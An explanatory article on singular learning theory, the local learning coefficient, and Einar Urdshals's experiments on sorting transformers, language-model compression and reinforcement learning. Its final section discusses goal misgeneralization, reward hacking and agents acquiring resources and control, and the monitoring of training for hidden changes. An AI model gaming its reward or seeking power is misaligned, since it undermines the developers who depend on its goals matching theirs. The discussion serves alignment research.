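# Einar Urdshals on singular learning theory and how neural networks learn

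## Who Einar Urdshals is, and the theory he works with

Einar Urdshals is a researcher at Timaeus, an AI safety organisation, who studies how neural networks change while they train. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training changes them in small steps to lower the loss, a measure of the network's errors. A network can reach the same loss by memorising its training data, which uses up much of its capacity, or by finding a general rule, which may use up little. Urdshals and his co-authors work with the local learning coefficient (LLC), a number meant to distinguish such solutions. They claim throughout their work that training trades accuracy against complexity, and that the LLC measures the complexity.

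The coefficient comes from singular learning theory (SLT), a branch of Bayesian statistics that the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed over about twenty years with his students and collaborators. It was a niche subject until a group at the University of Melbourne, including the mathematician Daniel Murfet, began to apply it to deep learning. Murfet left academia in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus, according to *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, a profile on the website of MATS, a research training programme.

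### From dark matter to neural networks

Urdshals trained as a physicist. His doctoral thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, *Dark matter electron interactions in detector materials* (2024), models what happens when a dark matter particle strikes an electron in a detector made of xenon, silicon, germanium or carbon. He did much of this work with the Chalmers physicist Riccardo Catena. The earliest paper in the thesis, *Crystal responses to general dark matter-electron interactions* (Catena, Emken and colleagues, 2021), derives a general description of such collisions in crystals and uses data from two experiments to limit how strong the interaction can be. In a later paper, Catena and Urdshals applied deep learning to the same problem.

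His first work on AI safety came out of a programme called AI Safety Camp and covered interpretability and the theory of agents. In 2024 he held an ERA Fellowship, which funds and mentors research on AI safety and governance. ERA Fellowship's *Our Fellows* lists his project as "Singular Learning Theory analysis of algorithmic transformers". (A transformer is the type of network behind today's language models, and an algorithmic one learns a small, well-defined task such as sorting.) The project led to an August 2024 LessWrong post, *Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers* (Micurie and Urdshals, 2024). Micurie is the username of Jasmina Urdshals, and the two thank Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus as one of their mentors. By January 2025 Einar Urdshals was listing both Timaeus and the fellowship as affiliations.

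Where the sources specify his role in joint work, it is mostly experimental. He ran all the experiments for the 2024 post and made its figures. Jasmina Urdshals helped to analyse and interpret the results, and they wrote the post together. The two contributed equally to the longer paper that followed, *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025). For *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025), he led the experimental work and ran every compression experiment, while Edmund Lau of the UK AI Security Institute developed the paper's theory and Murfet led the project. Most recently, he shares first authorship equally with Chris Elliott and David Quarel on *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026), which extends singular learning theory to agents that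 learn from rewards.

### Why neural networks are singular

Textbook statistics mostly deals with what SLT calls regular models. A model is a family of probability distributions, one for each setting of the parameters. It is regular if different parameters always give different distributions, and if a small change of the parameters in any direction changes the distribution at a nonzero rate. Technically, the second condition means that the Fisher information matrix, which records those rates, is invertible. Bayesian learning is simple for regular models because the posterior, the probability distribution over parameters given the data, narrows towards a bell curve around the best parameter as data accumulate.

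Neural networks break both conditions. The smallest example is a unit that multiplies its input x by a weight w and then multiplies the result by a second weight v, so that the output is v·w·x. Doubling w and halving v leaves the output unchanged. The same is true with ReLU units, a standard component that passes on positive signals and blocks negative ones. You can therefore tell from the architecture of such a network that it is singular, meaning not regular.

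In an interview with Filan (2024) on episode 31 of the podcast AXRP, Murfet called these scaling symmetries "boring" because they hold throughout parameter space. He is interested in freedom that differs from one solution to another. Suppose the little unit should always output zero. Any parameters with w = 0 or v = 0 achieve this, so the perfect parameters form a cross. Away from the centre, the parameters can move freely only along one arm. At the centre they can move along either arm, but moving in both directions at once makes the output wrong. SLT's term for this freedom is degeneracy, and the theory is mainly concerned with how qualitatively different solutions to the same problem have different amounts and kinds of it.

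### The volume law

To measure degeneracy, fix a parameter setting w* at which the loss has a local minimum, and ask how much room there is around it. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameters whose loss exceeds that of w* by at most ε. As ε shrinks, so does this volume, and a theorem gives the rate:

V(ε) ~ c·ε^λ·(−log ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a constant, the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, and m, a whole number called the multiplicity, adds a logarithmic correction. The theorem rests on Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 work on resolving singularities, but the easy cases need only school geometry. Suppose the loss rises as the sum of the squares of all d parameters. The parameters within tolerance then fill a d-dimensional ball of radius √ε, whose volume is proportional to ε^(d/2). So λ = d/2 and m = 1, and this holds for every regular model. If the loss depends on only eight of ten parameters,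 the other two can vary without changing it, and λ falls from 5 to 4. Murfet's rule of thumb is that λ is half the number of squares, though he warned that this is what the definition reduces to in such examples, not the definition itself.

The rule of thumb does not apply to the cross, whose loss behaves like v²w², with λ = 1/2 and m = 2. A plain valley, in which the loss is w² and v is free, also has λ = 1/2, but with m = 1. The cross therefore has more room by a factor of log(1/ε), which is a small difference compared with the effect of changing λ.

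The steepness of the walls does not affect λ. A narrow bowl and a wide one have different constants c but the same exponent. The LLC therefore differs from older measures of a solution's "flatness", which are based on the curvature of the loss. In their paper on compression, Urdshals and colleagues stress that for singular models, degeneracy comes first and curvature only afterwards.

The same paper relates λ to the number of bits needed to specify a model's weights precisely enough to keep the loss low. If a model has two weights, each between 0 and 1, its possible settings form a square. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the settings that keep the extra loss below ε fill a share ε^λ of that square, so specifying one takes about λ·log₂(1/ε) bits. For ε = 1/256, that is 8λ bits.

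- For a bowl, with both weights constrained, λ = 1. The good region is 1/256 of the square, and it takes about 8 bits to land in it.
- For a valley with one free weight, λ = 1/2. The good region is 1/16 of the square, for about 4 bits.
- For a more degenerate shape with λ = 1/4, such as a valley whose floor is so flat that the loss rises only as the fourth power of one weight, the region is a quarter of the square. That takes 2 bits.

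Every time the tolerance halves, the description grows by λ bits. All three landscapes have two parameters, so counting parameters would rate them equally complex, but the LLC does not. Urdshals's work uses "complexity" in the LLC's sense throughout, meaning that a solution is complex if its weights must be set precisely. The mathematics doesn't settle whether this matches what people ordinarily mean by a complex algorithm.

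### The free energy formula

The volume law describes the landscape. To get from there to learning, SLT asks which regions of parameter space the posterior favours after n data points. The answer is a quantity borrowed from statistical physics, the free energy F of a region: the negative logarithm of the total weight that the posterior gives it, before normalisation. Low free energy means a favoured region. Watanabe's formula is, to leading order,

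F ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is the average loss per data point at the best parameter in the region, and λ is the learning coefficient there.

A rough derivation shows where the two terms come from. Leaving aside the prior (the distribution over parameters assumed before any data), the posterior weights each parameter by e raised to minus n times its loss. The best point in the region therefore gets a weight of e^(−nL). A neighbour whose loss is higher by 1/n still counts for about a third as much, but one whose loss is higher by 10/n counts for almost nothing. So the region's total weight is roughly e^(−nL) times the volume of points within 1/n of the best, and by the volume law that volume is about n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of this product is the formula, nL + λ log n. The first term is the best point's total loss over the data, and the second is larger for narrower regions. The full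 version, which Elliott and colleagues set out before they generalise it, also has a term in log log n, which comes from the multiplicity, and terms that stay bounded as n grows, one of them from the prior.

Accuracy counts for more relative to complexity as the number of data points n increases, because n grows much faster than log n. In an invented example, a problem has a simple solution with L = 0.50 and λ = 10 and a complex one with L = 0.49 and λ = 30. At n = 1,000, the simple solution has a free energy of about 569 and the complex one about 697, so almost all of the posterior is on the simple solution, although it is less accurate. At n = 100,000, the figures are about 50,115 and 49,345, so the posterior favors the complex solution. The two free energies are equal near n = 19,800. The switch is abrupt because each solution's posterior weight depends exponentially on its free energy.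 The odds are about 7,000 to 1 for the simple solution at 18,800 data points and about 9,000 to 1 against it at 20,800. Such a switch is called a phase transition in SLT. Regular models have no counterpart to it, because their posterior just tightens around one point.

The learning coefficient λ also affects how well a Bayesian learner does on new data. After n training examples, the learner's expected error exceeds the lowest achievable value by about λ/n, so if two solutions are equally accurate, the one with the smaller λ generalises better.

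Two gaps separate this theory from the training of a real network. The first is that the formula is asymptotic, meaning it holds as n becomes large. The terms it omits could delay or remove a transition, which is why Murfet told Filan that scepticism was reasonable until experiments on toy models showed the predicted jumps. The second, wider gap is that large networks are trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), not by computing a posterior. SGD moves a single set of weights downhill in small steps, each computed from a batch of data. Murfet said that expecting SGD to pass through stages because a posterior would is "not a theoretically justified step at this point". Experiments can test this guess, and most of Urdshals's work consists of such tests.

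### How to estimate the coefficient

Nobody can compute the volume V(ε) directly for a network with millions of weights. The estimator that Lau, Murfet and their colleagues introduced gets at λ by another route. It starts from the trained weights w*, jostles them at random, and measures how far the loss rises on average:

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the jostled weights − loss at w*)

The jostling has to follow a posterior distribution confined to the neighbourhood of w*. Three settings control it: the sample size n, an "inverse temperature" β that fixes how strongly high loss counts against a point, and the strength γ of the pull back towards w*. At each step, the sampler moves the weights slightly to reduce the loss on a batch of data, pulls them slightly back towards w*, and adds random noise. This method is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, and Urdshals's two latest papers use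 a variant that adapts the step size to each weight.

The sum of squares shows why the recipe works. If the pull towards w* is weak, each constrained direction adds 1/(2nβ) to the average loss under this distribution, and free directions add nothing. The steepness of a constrained direction doesn't change its contribution, because the weights spread less in steeper directions. Eight constrained directions therefore raise the average loss by 8/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 4, the correct λ.

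It is less clear how far to trust the result in a real network. If the pull is too weak, the sampler may find lower loss than at w* and carry on training the model. If it is too strong, noise swamps the small rise in loss. Deep linear networks, which are products of matrices, are one demanding class of models where the true answer is known, and the estimates for them were fairly accurate at up to a hundred million parameters. Murfet found this surprising, and he thought the absolute values for language models were "most likely" wrong. He put more trust in how the estimate changes over training. Urdshals and colleagues likewise say the main limits of their framework are the probable gap between estimated and true values and the sensitivity to settings.

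Timaeus may only need to know how the LLC changes. Its research programme, developmental interpretability, tries to understand a finished network by following how its internal structure forms, which Urdshals and Urdshals compare to the study of embryos. Researchers save copies of the network during training, estimate the LLC of each, and look for a change in the network's internal mechanism at the points where the LLC moves quickly. Murfet and his colleagues found four or five developmental stages in a language model of about three million parameters, most of them barely visible in the loss. Murfet said that without the other measurements, reading the stages off the bumps in the loss curve "would feel like tea leaf reading".

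## Does the learning coefficient track what a network has learned?

Checking the LLC against a network's internal mechanism requires a network whose mechanism is already known. Urdshals used a small transformer that sorts lists of numbers. The interpretability researcher Callum McDougall had challenged LessWrong readers in October 2023 to explain how it works, and later published a solution. Micurie and Urdshals retrained this transformer for their 2024 post and compared its LLC with its internal mechanism at each stage of training. Their longer paper of January 2025 added more measurements and a study of the training data.

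### A transformer that sorts ten numbers

The model reads ten different whole numbers between 0 and 50, then a separator, and must output the numbers in ascending order. Its one layer contains only attention heads. A head gives each earlier item a weight, then passes on information from the items with high weights. Two tables, each with a row and a column for every number, describe most of what a head does here. The query-key (QK) circuit sets how strongly the current number attends to any other number. The output-value (OV) circuit sets how attending to a number changes the prediction.

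If the list is 8, 3, 5 and the model has just written 3, the QK circuit puts most weight on 5, the smallest number above 3, and the OV circuit copies 5 to the output. Copying shows up in the OV table as high values along the diagonal, where the row and column stand for the same number.

The one-head model reaches 100% accuracy near step 100 of training. Its LLC falls around step 1,000, although its accuracy does not change. At about the same time, regular stripes replace noise in the OV table, and the combined rank of the tables (roughly, how many independent patterns they contain) drops. The loss also dips around then, according to Urdshals and Urdshals, so the LLC was not the only sign of change.

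The baseline model has two heads. In the first hundred or so steps, the loss drops sharply and the LLC rises sharply. A plateau follows, during which the heads copy overlapping sets of numbers. From about step 1,000, the heads divide the numbers between them, each copying a few unbroken ranges, and the LLC falls. The two authors call this vocabulary-splitting and interpret it as a simplification, because each head now handles fewer numbers.

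The free energy formula explains only part of this. Loss and LLC both fall during the split, so a Bayesian posterior would put more weight on the later solution than on the overlapping one at any amount of data. The formula therefore doesn't explain why the network passes through the overlapping stage at all. The reason must lie in how gradient descent moves, perhaps because overlapping heads are easier to reach from a random start.

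### Changing the set-up

The post and the paper repeat the experiment, changing one thing at a time. Weight decay shrinks all weights a little at every step, and layer norm rescales the signals inside the network to a standard size.

| Model | LLC | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads (baseline) | Falls from about step 1,000 | Divide the numbers |
| One head | Falls slightly | Has nothing to divide |
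| No weight decay | Falls between about steps 2,000 and 10,000 | Divide the numbers, most clearly below 20 |
| No layer norm | Peaks near step 27,000, then falls until about 60,000 | Divide the numbers; accuracy reaches about 90% |
| Neither | Peaks just before step 400, falls until about 10,000, then creeps up | Divide the numbers partly, with noisy circuits |
| Noisy training data | Does not fall | One becomes roughly the opposite of the other |
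| Three heads | Falls | Two divide the numbers; the third opposes them |
| Four heads | Falls sharply near step 5,000 and slightly much later | Two divide the numbers, one opposes them, one copies everything |

The run without weight decay matters most, because weight decay pushes networks towards small weights and could have caused the simplification by itself. In that run, the heads still split and the LLC still falls. Urdshals and Urdshals conclude that networks may have a built-in bias towards simpler solutions. A footnote to the earlier post qualifies this, since the optimiser, Adam, applies some regularisation of its own.

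In the run without layer norm, the LLC tracked learning better than a cruder measure, the rank of the circuits. The rank collapsed early and the tables looked very tidy, but the model got only about 20% of its answers right, so a low rank can mean that the network has learned very little. The LLC did not start to fall until much later, when the model had begun to sort and its solution was both simpler and good.

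For the noisy data, the authors swapped neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists with a probability of 40% divided by the gap between them. Sorting correctly is still the best guess, because no swap is more likely than not. The result can be read as evidence for or against the LLC. The heads did not divide the numbers between them and the LLC did not drop, which fits the authors' interpretation. But the heads did take on distinct roles and the rank fell, and neither change was visible in the LLC.

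In the three-head model, the third head starts to oppose the other two near step 5,900, but neither the LLC nor the rank reflects this. Late in the baseline run, the QK tables sharpen into triangular regions, long after the LLC has settled. The size of an LLC drop also isn't proportional to how far the heads specialise. The one-head model is the hardest case to explain by specialisation, since its LLC falls even though a single head has no other head to divide the work with. Some of the drop in the two-head model may therefore come from the same general tidying-up of the circuits. Micurie and Urdshals call it intuitive to attribute the drop to specialisation but add that "we don't have conclusive evidence for this".

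The paper does not settle the matter either. It draws the boundaries between stages partly by eye, using the circuits, the loss, the rank and the LLC itself, so the LLC helps define some of the stages it is supposed to track. The paper uses three random seeds for the baseline. A stronger test would be to force the two heads to keep overlapping and check whether the LLC still falls.

A commenter on the post asked for a different control, with the outputs in random order so there is no rule to learn. The authors replied that they hoped to vary the amount of noise, and that they had no strong intuition about the loss landscape for a finite random dataset. The commenter also questioned their measure of "translational symmetry", which checks whether the tables look alike along lines parallel to the diagonal, as they should if sorting depends only on the difference between two numbers. The commenter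 doubted that differences between numbers mean anything inside the network, where each number has its own learned representation. The authors conceded that the measure was "somewhat arbitrary" but expected alternatives to give much the same result. In their paper, they track training with the loss, the LLC and the rank instead.

### What the training data decide

Some models learn the other arrangement in the table, in which one head opposes the rest. Urdshals and Urdshals call it copy-suppression, after a similar mechanism that McDougall and colleagues found in the language model GPT-2. One head copies every number, while the other attends to the same numbers and lowers their scores. When Urdshals and Urdshals replaced the suppressing head's output with its average, accuracy stayed the same, but the loss rose slightly and the predictions became less certain. The suppressing head therefore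 increases this model's confidence in correct answers, whereas suppression in GPT-2 seems to reduce overconfidence.

Which arrangement appears depends largely on the gaps between neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists, and the second head does more when those gaps vary more. With an average gap of about 5, one head almost switches off when the variance of the gaps is up to about 7. The model develops copy-suppression when the variance is between roughly 7.6 and 10.5, and splits the vocabulary from 10.8.

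The average gap also affects the size of the ranges. To choose 12 over 15 when the current number is 10, a head must attend more strongly to 12, and the difference in attention is roughly the slope of the QK table times the gap. Smaller gaps need steeper slopes, which a head can produce over a shorter range. In the experiments, slope times gap stayed nearly constant while the average gap varied about tenfold, but no experiment altered the slopes directly to confirm the explanation. Mean and variance also do not fully determine what the heads learn. Lists of 10 numbers with mean gap 2.2 and variance 2.2 lead to copy-suppression, while lists of 23 numbers with almost the same mean and variance leave one head switched off.

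The paper also uses the LLC to explain why copy-suppression is hard to undo. A vocabulary-splitting model changed to copy-suppression when training continued on closely spaced lists, but the reverse did not work. The paper suggests that the copy-suppressing model has a considerably lower LLC and so sits in a broader basin. This comparison is shaky because the paper estimates the two LLCs on different data and with different settings, including the strength of the pull towards the starting weights, which was 56 in one case and 32 in the other.

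### From sorting lists to compressing language models

Nobody has a full account of the mechanism inside a large language model, so in their October 2025 compression paper, Urdshals and colleagues check the LLC against how coarsely you can store a network's weights before its predictions get worse, which can be measured in any network. They start from a theorem about sending data. A sender transmits n data points to a receiver who knows the family of models but not the right parameters. In a two-part code, the sender first names a parameter setting and then encodes the data using the probabilities that setting assigns.

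With a tolerance of ε, the first part still has length about λ log(1/ε), and the imprecision adds about nε over the n data points. The total is smallest when ε is about λ/n, where it is λ log n to leading order. More precisely, the theorem gives the excess length, relative to a sender who knows the true distribution, as λ log n − (m−1) log log n plus a bounded term. For a regular model, this is the textbook (d/2) log n. The proof assumes independent data points, and the paper calls this a "severe theoretical weakness" for language.

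Practical compression shrinks the weights, not the data, and the paper connects the two with a looser argument. Quantization rounds each of the d weights to a grid with spacing h, so a grid cell has volume h^d. If the cell may be no larger than the region of good parameters, then h^d is at most about ε^λ, and so

bits per weight ≈ (λ/d)·log₂(1/ε)

But a cell with a small enough volume may still not fit inside the region. For the valley with one free weight, where λ = 1/2 and ε = 1/256, the formula gives an average of 2 bits per weight. But the constrained weight needs a spacing of about 1/16, or 4 bits, and a uniform grid uses 4 bits for the free weight too. The bowl needs the same number of bits, although its λ is twice as high. Ordinary rounding can't take advantage of a free direction in the way the formula assumes, so the formula is better read as a guide than as a prediction.

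The experiments use Pythia, a family of language models all trained on the same data in the same order. Its developers published checkpoints, which are copies of each model saved at many points in training. For models from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Urdshals and colleagues found the smallest number of grid levels that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5. They plotted this number against the estimated LLC at each checkpoint. The points lie close to a straight line, with an R² (the share of variation the line accounts for) of 0.98 or more over the checkpoints included in the fits.

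The paper presents the line as expected from the formula, but bits are the logarithm of the number of levels, so the formula predicts that log₂ of the levels should rise in a straight line and the levels themselves should grow exponentially. The R² can't distinguish the two shapes, because a straight line fits a perfect exponential with an R² of about 0.99 over a doubling and about 0.97 over a quadrupling.

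A bigger problem is that the formula predicts a tiny effect. With a tolerance of 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so the formula reduces to λ/d. The estimated LLCs are in the hundreds, and λ = 300 with 6.9 billion weights gives about 0.00000004 bits per weight. Changes in λ over training would alter this by a similarly negligible amount. Either the true coefficients are vastly larger than the estimates, or the bits depend mainly on the constant c in the volume law, which reflects the steepness of the walls and is missing from the formula. The experiment shows that the two quantities rise together, but it doesn't confirm the formula.

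Even the shared trend may only reflect training time, because each line follows one model through training, and both the LLC and the number of levels rise as it trains. Plotting the levels against training steps gives curves of similar shape, and anything else that grows steadily during training could produce a comparable fit. The choice of checkpoints also helps the fits, which omit some of the plotted points and stop at step 90,000 because the original training runs seemed unstable after that.

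Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2026) offer one such alternative in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*. They followed open language models of up to 32 billion parameters and attributed quantization error to an interplay between the learning rate (the size of the training steps) and other training settings. They found that once the learning rate decays, quantization error and validation loss diverge, largely independently of the amount of training data. This doesn't refute the LLC account, since the learning rate may also affect the LLC. Comparing models with equal training time but different learning-rate schedules would help separate the two explanations, by showing whether the LLC still predicts which models compress better.

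Other forms of compression gave weaker results. Factorization replaces a weight matrix with a product of thinner ones. Models with a higher LLC mostly tolerated less of it, but for the 6.9-billion-parameter model the relation flattened late in training. Adding noise in proportion to each weight did more damage at a higher LLC, as expected. Noise of a fixed size gave no clear pattern, probably because the weights change in scale during training. Such a change affects the constant c but not λ, which is further reason to think constants matter at practical tolerances. Removing attention heads at random produced curves too irregular to compare with the LLC.

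### How far to trust the estimates

Urdshals and colleagues also use the compression results to check their LLC estimates, and they explain why the estimates need checking. The convergence theorems for the sampling method assume conditions that not all neural networks meet. The estimates should not depend on the inverse temperature β, but in practice they do, and the one value of β with a theoretical justification did not give stable estimates in their models. They also consider estimates in the hundreds unrealistic for networks with billions of weights. They therefore compare checkpoints of one model under fixed settings and hope that any distortion is constant across checkpoints.

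The settings are chosen partly by trial and error. The usual procedure, which Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) describe in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, is to try many step sizes and temperatures on a few checkpoints and look for a plateau where the estimate stops depending on the step size. Urdshals and Urdshals searched for similar plateaus. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains that raising nβ keeps the sampler closer to the solution and reduces bias, but also makes the estimate noisier. The November 2026 paper *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* left the question of how best to tune a closely related procedure to future work.

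Some evidence supports the method. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2025), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, found that changing the learning rate, batch size and momentum shifts the estimates as one would expect of a complexity measure. The benchmark study *From Global to Local* (2025) found that samplers with adaptive step sizes, like the one in the compression paper, do best on deep linear networks, where the estimates are fairly accurate. In an online discussion, *We have pretty robust measurements of complexity of algorithms from SLT*, one participant objected that the large networks in such tests are all linear, so the results are weak evidence about large nonlinear ones. The objection is fair, because no one has an exact LLC for a deep nonlinear network to compare the estimates with.

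The LLC is also defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a network in mid-training is rarely at one. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, works out what the standard estimator returns on a plain slope. The jostled weights drift downhill and their average loss drops below the starting point, so the estimate is negative, and its size grows with the square of the slope. This error fades as training levels off, which by itself would make the estimate rise. The fading error could therefore account for some of the steady rise in the Pythia models, but it is a poor explanation for the drop in the sorting model, whose LLC stays at its lower value after the loss has gone flat.

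## What this would mean for alignment, and where the argument is disputed

AI alignment is the problem of making sure that an AI system tries to do what people want. Most current methods shape what the system learns from, so they depend on what training tends to produce. Elliott and colleagues contrast two views of what training tends to produce in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards.

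On what they call the standard view, training refines a policy (the rule by which an agent chooses its actions) and adds to it, and falls short of the best policy only if the optimiser is flawed or the computing power runs out. This view has considerable merit, because gradient descent changes the weights a little at a time, and a network with a useful skill can build on it. Even the paper's own experiment partly fits this view. Elliott and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a gridworld, a simple environment made of squares. At an earlier stage of training, the mouse headed for the top-left corner, by way of the cheese if possible. By the end, it went to the cheese wherever it was. The corner-seeking policy is already optimal when the cheese lies above and to the left, so the final policy can be seen as an extension of it.

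On the SLT-informed view, a later policy can use a different algorithm from an earlier one. Training can also stay at a simple policy when a better one exists, because an ideal Bayesian learner with the same amount of data would choose the simple policy too. In that case a better optimiser would not help, but more data or different data might. Safety tests of an early version are a fair guide to later versions if training only refines policies, but they may not be if training can replace the algorithm.

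### When the simpler policy wins

The argument for the SLT-informed view uses the free energy formula with regret in place of loss. Regret is how far a policy's average return falls short of the best achievable, and the return is the reward from one episode, or attempt at the task. Compare the optimal policy with a simpler one whose regret is higher by δG and whose LLC is lower by δλ. After n episodes, the extra regret costs the simpler policy n·δG, while its simplicity saves it δλ·log n. The posterior therefore favours the simpler policy when

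δλ > (n/log n)·δG

Elliott and colleagues point out that theoretical guarantees of alignment, where they exist, assume that training gets close enough to an optimal policy and that this policy is safe. They let δG be the largest shortfall the guarantee allows and call any policy with a larger one misaligned. The posterior can still favour a misaligned policy if it is simple enough. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) had already made this argument for supervised learning in *You Are What You Eat*. They warn that training may favour a simpler, misaligned solution for some interval, even if the intended solution fits the data best.

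In the gridworld, the average LLC estimate was about 200 higher for the final policy than for the corner-seeking one. With a saving of that size, the inequality favors a simpler policy at 10,000 episodes if that policy gives up less than about 0.18 of return per episode, where reaching the cheese in one step earns 1. The limit falls to about 0.003 at a million episodes and 0.000004 at a billion, so more training weakens the argument for any fixed gap in regret. These figures are only illustrations, because multiplying every reward by ten multiplies δG by ten and leaves the LLC unchanged. The number of episodes at which the better policy takes over therefore depends partly on the reward scale the designer chooses.

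The effect is strongest when two policies differ little in regret, which happens when the situations that separate them are rare in training. Suppose the simpler policy loses half a unit of return in those situations and nothing elsewhere. At a million episodes, it is favored if they make up fewer than about one episode in 180. If they never occur, the two policies have equal regret and, ignoring lower-order terms, the simpler one is favored at every n, by a margin that grows with more data of the same kind.

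The argument also assumes that the optimal policy is the safe one, although nothing in the inequality concerns safety. If the designer has specified the wrong reward, the highest-scoring policy may be the dangerous one, and a bias towards simplicity could delay its emergence.

### Three kinds of failure

The gridworld experiment bears on goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Elliott and colleagues note that if training had stopped while the mouse was still heading for the corner, the policy would have counted as misaligned, assuming the designer wanted the mouse to seek the cheese. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Abdel Sadek and colleagues in which the cheese was always in the corner during training. The agent learned to go to the corner, and went there even when the cheese was elsewhere. Going to the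 corner and seeking the cheese have equal regret in that training set-up, so the theory predicts that the agent will learn the simpler policy however long training lasts. The result fits the theory, but does not show that simplicity was the cause.

The other two applications are conjectures. Reward hacking means scoring well on a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second network trained to predict human preferences. If "longer answers are better" fits the preference data about as well as a complex notion of quality, the free energy formula predicts that the reward model will learn the simpler rule. Training the language model against it then amplifies the mistake. Here the simplicity bias causes the error in the reward model. Once that model is frozen, a policy that exploits it has low regret as measured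 by the reward model.

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals would all seek resources and control, because these help with almost any goal. Elliott and colleagues suggest a different reason, which is that a general habit of acquiring resources could be simpler to represent than hundreds of policies tailored to different environments. An agent trained in many environments might do best by recognising each one and acting accordingly, but the posterior might still favour the simpler habit, even where it gets less reward. In a related speculation, Murfet told Filan that if learning favours solutions that survive small errors in the weights, an agent might come to prefer making its environment safe for its own mistakes. Testing either idea would require LLC estimates for power-seeking and tailored policies in the same set of environments.

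### Does gradient descent behave like the posterior?

The inequality describes a Bayesian posterior, but developers train agents with SGD. The two are related because the posterior weights policies by an estimate of their regret, and SGD descends the gradient of the same estimate. Beyond that, Elliott and colleagues call the relationship "an open challenge". It is unclear what n should be for SGD, though they tie it loosely to the number of episodes the agent has seen.

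The argument connects SGD to the Bayesian posterior through the "Bayesian antecedent hypothesis", which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2023. Under this hypothesis, when SGD jumps from one plateau to another, the posterior has a phase transition between the same two regions. The gridworld results fit, since regret falls and the LLC estimate rises when the mouse switches from one policy to the next. The sorting transformer is harder to fit, because its loss and LLC fall together when the heads specialise, and those two changes alone would not produce a phase transition. Lower-order terms, such as the prior, would have to produce it for the hypothesis to hold there.

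Plateaus in reinforcement learning also have a more ordinary explanation. An agent learns from the actions it tries, so one that nearly always moves up or left gets little evidence that moving right would have earned a reward. It could stay on a poor policy for that reason alone.

Filan also pointed out to Murfet that the size of a network's initial weights can change how it learns, but in the free energy formula the starting distribution would enter only through the prior, whose contribution stops mattering as n grows. Murfet said that this contribution was "not insignificant" at the sample sizes in his group's toy experiments. He also expects the link to SGD to seem to be only of theoretical interest if the LLC keeps matching internal structure, because the coefficient has a sensible meaning without that link. That is a reasonable defence of the LLC as a measuring tool, but it doesn't help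 the alignment argument, which depends on SGD favouring roughly the same solutions as the posterior.

### Which solutions count as simple?

Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, accepts that SGD is close enough to Bayesian learning, but he objects that a low LLC need not mean a simple function. What a learner tends to find depends on its prior and on how its parameters map to functions. He argues that SLT abstracts away from both and therefore can't explain why neural networks generalise well from limited data.

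His example is a machine with 15 parameters that learns polynomials:

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴

Skalse argues that, given the single data point (1, 1), the machine is biased towards complicated solutions such as x⁴ over f(x) = 1, which looks like the natural guess, because more changes to the parameters leave the complicated solutions unchanged. The example does not quite work, because if the inputs vary enough to determine the polynomial, each of the five coefficients adds 1/2 to λ whether it is zero or not, so λ = 5/2 for both functions. The multiplicity m is 11 for the constant and 7 for x⁴, which slightly favours the constant.

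The general point still holds, though. In the discussion under Skalse's post, Murfet agreed that one can build a model in which the simpler-looking function has the higher LLC. He distinguished the LLC from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. The LLC measures how hard it is to refine an almost correct parameter within a particular model, so the same function can be simple for one architecture and complex for another. Murfet thought SLT came close to explaining how a model with too many parameters can generalise at all, but conceded that it does not yet explain why neural networks in particular do so. He also conceded that some writing about SLT had given readers the wrong impression.

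Patrick Forré of the University of Amsterdam objected that the learning coefficient does depend on the prior and the parameter map. That is true, but a theorem that holds for every map doesn't identify which functions are simple for a transformer. Another commenter sketched a partial answer. If a narrow network generated the data and a wider one learns from it, the wider network's spare units give it extra freedom and a lower LLC. Networks would then tend to learn functions that smaller networks can compute.

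The implication for alignment is that intuition is an unreliable way to estimate δλ. "Go to the corner" sounds simpler than "find the cheese", and the LLC estimates are consistent with that. But whether "acquire resources" is simpler than a set of tailored policies depends on the network, and can't be determined from how short its description is in English.

A more technical criticism concerns λ itself. *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* considers a network with 256 parameters that learns to output zero. Its exact coefficient is 64, but the effective value is far lower at realistic amounts of data. The network's possible outputs have components whose sizes shrink exponentially, and n data points reveal only about log n of them. The estimate therefore grows roughly as the square of log n and would reach 64 only at astronomical values of n. The post still endorses the estimator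 as a measure of effective complexity. But if δλ changes with n, the inequality can't be used with one fixed value, and the point where a better policy takes over could shift substantially.

### Watching and steering training

Developmental interpretability could help by detecting changes in a network that do not show in its behaviour. In the gridworld, the LLC drifts down late in training while the policy barely changes, which suggests that the network is reorganising internally. Elliott and colleagues propose finding such changes by estimating the LLC for separate layers. A developer could then inspect the checkpoints before and after each one. A flat LLC curve would not prove that nothing had changed, because some of the changes in the sorting transformer did not show up in the LLC.

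A more ambitious aim is to control what forms. Baker and colleagues (2025) studied a small language model using susceptibilities, which measure how much some property of the network, averaged over the posterior, changes when the training data shift slightly. The term comes from physics, where it can describe how much a magnetic field magnetises a material. Researchers can estimate a susceptibility without retraining the network, by making small random changes to the weights and checking whether the property and the loss on a given piece of text vary together.

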